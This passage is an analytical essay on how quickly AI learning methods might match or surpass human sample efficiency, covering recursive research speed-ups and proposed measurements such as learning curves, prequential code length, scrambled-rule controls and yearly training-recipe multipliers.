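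Time may be harder to save than computation. An improved learning method helps with research only after someone has used it to train a model and put that model to work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay, along with how much each improvement helps research and how much harder the next one is to find. If each generation of models takes six months and needs half as much data as the last, closing a 100,000-fold gap takes 17 generations, or more than eight years. If each takes three months and needs a tenth as much data as the last, it takes 15 months. Finding ideas faster than developers can train models with them doesn't shorten this much, unless each generation uses several.

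### How much AI already speeds up AI research

A company needs far more than ten times as many researchers to make research run ten times faster. In a rough calculation, Davidson supposes that a company's AIs and people together do ten times as much thinking as before, and that thinking accounts for half of research progress and computation for the rest. Software then improves about three times faster (the square root of ten). On the same assumptions, a tenfold speed-up would take a hundred times as much thinking. With only the threefold speed-up, a 100,000-fold gap would close in a little over three years at the rate estimated for computation.

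Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this process could sustain itself, with each improvement causing a larger one. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Suppose that researchers find a 10% improvement in algorithms. By their estimates, it raises the index by about 0.65 points. If each point makes research 9% more productive, research becomes about 6% more productive, and eventually algorithms are about 6% better again. That improvement leads to one of about 3.4%, then 2%, and so on, for a total of roughly 24%. The feedback more than doubles the original gain but dies away. It would keep growing if each point made research more than about 15% more productive:

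1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

The 1 is the return to research effort, and the 6.5 is how strongly the index responds to better algorithms. The 9% is their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared, so they conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun. They also say the figure has been rising.

The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The return of 1 is based on the assumption that algorithms have improved threefold a year and research effort has grown at the same rate. If algorithms have really improved tenfold a year, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the estimate of 9%. If fixed hardware halves the return, as Davidson fears it might, the threshold rises to 31%.

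Reports from inside companies suggest large and growing benefits, but most don't measure discovery. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in their productivity, and Anthropic reported about a fourfold increase with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. AI systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

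Such help may go to the wrong part of the problem. A program that makes chips run faster is easy to test, so AIs will probably get good at writing such programs before they get good at designing a new kind of learner. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this could cause a temporary spurt of progress. If two necessary steps each use half of the computation and AI cuts what one of them uses by a factor of a thousand, the total falls only by about half. Developers might report rapid progress in AI research for a year or two while the number of examples a model needs barely changes.

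Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but that no system can yet design and develop its own successor, and that this outcome isn't inevitable. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gives a probability of over 60% that AI research with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. Even if he is right, a much better learning method might not be found by then, because an AI could build its own successor with today's data-hungry methods.

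In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) notes that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet. He sees little point in this if a system that learns like a person is close, so he takes the spending as a reason to doubt that it is. Davidson's scenario could explain the spending another way, because companies that want to automate AI research first have to teach those skills with existing methods. A company may also pay for both methods because it is unsure which will work better.

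Patel has said he finds the usual thinking about an intelligence explosion clumsy, but the Dwarkesh Podcast feed had listed no essay on this by the start of October 2026. It had listed an August interview with Ryan Greenblatt on whether human-level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032, and a September debate among AI researchers about how close self-improvement is.

### Reaching human-level learning and passing it

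The human brain proves that human-level learning is possible, and researchers can study it for clues. They have no example of a system that learns ten times better than people across many tasks. The published rates of progress also come from models that, counting all their training, need far more data than a person does. Those rates are evidence of how fast developers might catch up with human learning. Applying them beyond that point assumes that further improvements will be no harder to find.

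Progress after parity could slow considerably and still be rapid. If the first threefold improvement took a year and each further one took twice as long as the one before, a system would have a ninefold lead after three years and a tenfold lead about five months later. But if people already extract most of the information in a task's examples, no amount of research will produce a tenfold lead on that task.

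Once AIs learn as well as humans, they could also do the research that people do now. If the commenter on Davidson's essay is right that AI research can't accelerate before then, catching up could take ten years at a threefold improvement per year. A tenfold lead over humans could then follow in two or three months if research sped up tenfold. In Davidson's own scenario, research accelerates while AIs are still poor learners, so both catching up and any lead that follows could come within a year or two.

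The ARC games provide the closest we have to a record of a system overtaking people. Within six months of the games' release, the best models went from failing almost completely to using fewer actions than the typical successful human player. That improvement is faster than any in the table. But part of it came from better harnesses, and perhaps from practice on similar games, so it is weak evidence of how fast the models' underlying learning method improved.

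## Measurements that would tell the views apart

A model can seem to learn a skill quickly because it already knew most of it. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) demonstrated this with small networks that learned to predict chess moves. In about 7% of positions, the player is in check and has to protect the king. The networks received the replies to check as input but were not trained to predict them, so training never corrected an illegal guess in these positions.

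One of these networks gave about half its probability to moves that were illegal only because the king was in check. But the legal reply it ranked highest was the move actually played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a network that had received the full signal. When Marosi and Antal restored the signal, the most advanced networks reached the target level with less than 1% of the data that a new network needed (3.1% to 7.5% if we count a short warm-up on other positions). The restored data quickly taught the network to stop ignoring checks, while its ranking of the legal replies stayed the same.

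Marosi and Antal then taught a scrambled rule, in which a fixed code replaced each correct move with a different one. The two rules were equally hard for new networks to learn. Networks already trained on chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one, so much of their apparent speed came from what they had already learned about escaping check. Any test of learning could include a scrambled version like this.

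Leaked test material causes a similar problem, and may have inflated scores on the older ARC puzzles. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses custom-built applications with arbitrary rules, such as which letter case to use in a notification. Each of the 160 tasks has three versions with different rules, so an agent that follows a habit can pass at most one version. When agents weren't given the rule, their success rate fell to 8% or less.

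GPT-6 Astra passed 76% of the computer tasks under one rule, but only 38% under all three. Much of this drop could come from having to pass three versions of a task instead of one. If Astra had a 76% chance of passing each version and its failures were independent, it would pass all three about 44% of the time.

A model can also learn successfully and still score low. Astra answered 98% of questions about the rules for robot tasks correctly, but completed only 20% of those tasks. It had learned the rules but couldn't carry them out with a robot arm, so a test should measure learning and execution separately.

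Scaffolding can raise or lower a score without any change to the model, as Astra's two ARC results showed. Even in the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with OpenAI's features, according to The Next Web. Running last year's model in this year's harness too would show how much of a gain came from the scaffolding. Scores capped near the human level, like those for the ARC games, don't measure performance above the cap. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a visual harness on those games, also reports the total number of actions, so readers can distinguish between runs with the same score.

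### Starting level and rate of learning

Suppose two learners predict the answers to four examples and see the right answer after each prediction. A prediction that gives probability p to the right answer has a loss of −log₂ p bits, so the loss is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and 2 bits at 25%.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
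| Learner B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

B has the lower total because it started ahead, but A learned faster. A's probability for the right answer rose from 25% to 84%, while B's rose from 50% to 62%. If both trends continued for one more example, A's total would rise by 0.125 bits and B's by 0.6, leaving A with the lower total. The ranking therefore also depends on when the test stops.

The total is called the prequential code length:

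L = −Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ)

Here pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability the learner gives to the right answer yᵢ after learning from only the earlier examples. The name comes from a way of sending data in which two people start with identical copies of a learner, and one sends the other the answers in order. The better the learner predicts an answer, the fewer bits the sender needs. After each answer, both people train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), a network coded the labels of a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits in about 4,100 bits, or 2.1% of the bits needed to send them without a model.

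Prequential code length gives a better score for learning early and requires no pass mark. It also works for different kinds of learning, and *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) uses it to compare learning from the context window with learning by fine-tuning on one scale. People could take the same test by dividing 100 points among the possible answers according to how likely each seems.

It is a flawed measure of learning because it includes whatever the learner knew at the start. One correction is to subtract the bits the finished learner would have needed for the same answers, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls the difference regret. If we use the bits each learner needed for its last answer as its finished level, A's regret is 2.75 bits and B's is 0.6. But regret rises both when a learner learns more and when it learns more slowly. A third learner that needed 2,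 2, 2 and 0.25 bits for the four answers would start and finish level with A but learn later, and its regret would be 5.25 bits.

The full curve avoids this confusion. B reaches a loss of 1 bit without seeing any examples, while A needs one example. To reach 0.7 bits, A needs two examples and B needs three. A's data-efficiency multiplier over B is therefore 0 at 1 bit and 1.5 at 0.7 bits, so a fair report would give the multiplier at several loss levels.

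*EvaLearn* (2025) tried to measure learning separately from starting ability by giving nine models sequences of seven related problems, with feedback after each. DeepSeek-R1 solved 55.7% of the problems when they were given separately and 46.4% when they were given in sequence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 28.4% to 35.6%. Newer models have long replaced both, but the result shows that a high initial score doesn't guarantee that a model benefits from experience. DeepSeek-R1's score may have fallen simply because the prompt was longer.

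### Learning curves for people and models

In the most direct test, researchers would give adults and models the same newly invented tasks and measure both after 1, 2, 4, 8 and more examples. They would choose tasks on which both start at chance, let both keep notes, and add a scrambled version of each task. They would publish every person's curve, including those of people who never reached the required level, and set no upper limit on a model's lead. For a model's learning to count as "far beyond human level", the human n(e) divided by the model's n(e) would have to reach 10.

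Some of the tasks should involve operating unfamiliar robots, which Byrnes and *The data black hole at the center of AI* both cite as something people learn quickly. Liu and colleagues had people complete every task through the models' interface, so they already have most of the equipment. They tested models with the full rule supplied, though, which gives one point on a curve.

Outside researchers can run this test on any publicly available model, but it would be expensive. *CL-bench* (2026), the paper that introduced the test with fictional legal systems and invented game rules, reports that experts spent an average of 20 hours on each of the test's 500 contexts, or 10,000 hours in total. Researchers would also need new tasks for every round, because the company receives the old ones as prompts. Only the company can check whether its training data contained similar tasks.

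### A yearly figure for training recipes

A company could test whether pretraining is becoming more sample-efficient by setting aside a fixed body of text and training a model on it each year with its latest recipe. Each year it would report how much of that text the new recipe needs to match the previous year's loss. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison on a small scale. Models that first trained on an artificial language with nested phrases reached the ordinary model's loss in 29% fewer steps on average, including the steps spent on the artificial language, which is a multiplier of about 1.4 in training steps. As the work on cellular automata showed, the multiplier will be too high if the old recipe isn't well tuned.

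The company should make the comparison twice, once with computation held fixed and once with as much as the new recipe can use. If the multiplier rises only in the second case, the gain in sample efficiency comes from using more computation, as Knoche expects. Outsiders can run both comparisons on public recipes, and the NanoGPT Slowrun already comes close to doing so. The laboratories would have to test their own best recipes, but they could publish the multiplier without revealing the method.

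Loss averages over everything in the text, so the company could also count how often a model has to see a fact before it learns it. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer, then gave the models a multiple-choice quiz. They fitted the chance of a right answer after x such sentences as

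F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

where a higher α means a more efficient learner. The fitted α ranged from 0.084 to 0.120. These look close together, but the curve is so flat that they imply very different amounts of data:

| Model | α | Sentences needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 209 million weights | 0.084 | about 840 |
| Llama design, 208 million weights | 0.103 | about 240 |
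| Llama design, 360 million weights | 0.120 | about 110 |

By this calculation, the newer design cut the data needed by a factor of 3.5, and making the model 1.7 times larger cut it by a further factor of 2.2. The counts are rough because the formula fits common facts badly. Under the formula, the GPT-2 model would have only a 72% chance of answering correctly after seeing a fact in a million sentences, but it answered 83% of questions correctly for facts that appeared at least 1,024 times.

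Model size made a more consistent difference on rarer facts. On facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times, accuracy increased with size within every design, from 26–29% for the small models to 29–33% for the larger ones. On more common facts, the small Llama model beat all the larger models. A yearly test should therefore concentrate on rare facts. Christoph and colleagues did not train any model with more than half a billion weights, so nobody knows whether the trend continues at the size companies use.

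### Teaching a deployed model something new

A company's customers care more about how many examples a finished model needs to learn their work. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. Accuracy jumped after 50 examples on some tasks, but on others it hardly changed until much later, then rose sharply. On most tasks, it levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. The model's accuracy before fine-tuning did not reliably predict how many examples it would need.

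Je and Raffel found that gradients, the changes each example would make to the model's weights, better predict how many examples a task needs. If the examples that the model is unsure about would change the weights in similar ways, it can learn the task from a few of them. If the changes conflict, it needs more. From 32 labelled examples per task, this method predicted the area under the learning curve with an average error of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. The curve plots the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, so an error of that size, if it shifted the whole curve sideways, would change the number of examples by a factor of about two.

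For a target of 90% of the best attainable performance, labelling all 5,000 examples wasted an average of 2,602 labels per task. Using the prediction cut the waste to 701 but required one extra training run. The method works poorly when the model never gets close to human performance. On two broad exam collections, the model stayed below about 75% of the human level even after 10,000 examples.

Repeating this experiment every year could easily mislead, because the number of examples needed to teach a model a new skill could fall while its learning process stayed the same. Marosi and Antal found that the data needed to restore a missing skill fell steeply as a network improved at everything else. They compared each network with one that had received the full signal. Once the full-signal network had passed the target level, each further 2.7-fold rise in its odds of answering correctly cut the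 data needed to about a tenth in chess and web text, and to about a quarter in notation for molecules. If the number of examples also fell for scrambled rules, that would be stronger evidence that the learning process had improved.

Training logs may also help tell the views apart. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses prequential coding to estimate how much generally useful information a model absorbs during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning draws out an ability the model already has, it should take few bits in total, and each new example should add less. Teaching a new ability should take many bits, and the number added per example may rise for a while. So far, only theory and toy models support this distinction. Researchers can test it on open models, but for a closed model, only the company has the logs and full control of the weights.

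### Whether one task helps with the next

Suppose a model needs 400 examples to learn a task from scratch, but only 100 if it has already learned another task. To find out whether the earlier task itself helped, researchers would give another copy of the model the same amount of unrelated practice before teaching it the later task. They would also retest the first model on the earlier task afterwards, in case it had forgotten it.

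The chess networks show why the unrelated practice matters. Marosi and Antal took a network that had trained only on games without checks and taught it 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player can't block. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in new positions with knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. Training on the same number of ordinary moves had the same effect on the blocking positions. So learning to answer knight checks didn't help the network with checks it had to block.

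Liu and colleagues found that the strongest agents could apply a rule in an application with an unfamiliar layout. Nobody knows whether learning one set of rules also makes those agents quicker to learn another. Outsiders could test this for learning within a context window, but they would need the company's help to test it for learning that makes lasting changes to a closed model's weights.

### What each view predicts

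Supporters of these views haven't published numerical predictions for such tests, so the predictions below are my reading of their arguments.

| Measurement | A far better learner could come quickly | Human-level learning is far off | The gap is smaller and closes gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning curves on invented tasks | Models trail people on unfamiliar ideas, then overtake them within months or a few years | Models trail people by a wide margin and hardly gain on them | Models are close to people where their knowledge helps, and gain steadily elsewhere |
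| Yearly multiplier on fixed text | Modest at first, then several-fold within a year | Close to 1 | Above 1 every year, mostly through extra computation |
| Examples needed to teach a new skill | Thousands at first, then about as many as a person needs, or fewer | Hundreds or thousands for each skill, year after year | Fewer each year, with a slower fall for scrambled rules |
| Help from one task with the next | Little at first, then help across distant fields | Little outside closely related tasks | More each year, field by field |

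The first two views predict nearly the same results until a new method works or AIs take over AI research. In the comments on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Byrnes said his and Bouchard's readings of the present gap sounded "very compatible". A year without improvement would therefore count against Knoche without favouring either of the first two views over the other.

To go from parity to a tenfold lead in three years, the ratio of examples humans need to examples models need has to grow about 2.2-fold a year, or 21% a quarter. Quarterly ratios of 0.20, 0.24, 0.34, 0.55 and 1.00 would be worrying because the ratio grows by a larger factor each time. At the last quarter's growth rate, the lead would reach tenfold about a year later. To be worrying, the rise would also have to appear in unrelated kinds of task, and older models in the newest harness would have to show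 little of it. If the ratio reached 1.00 on ordinary tasks but stayed near 0.20 on scrambled ones, the models would mostly have gained knowledge.
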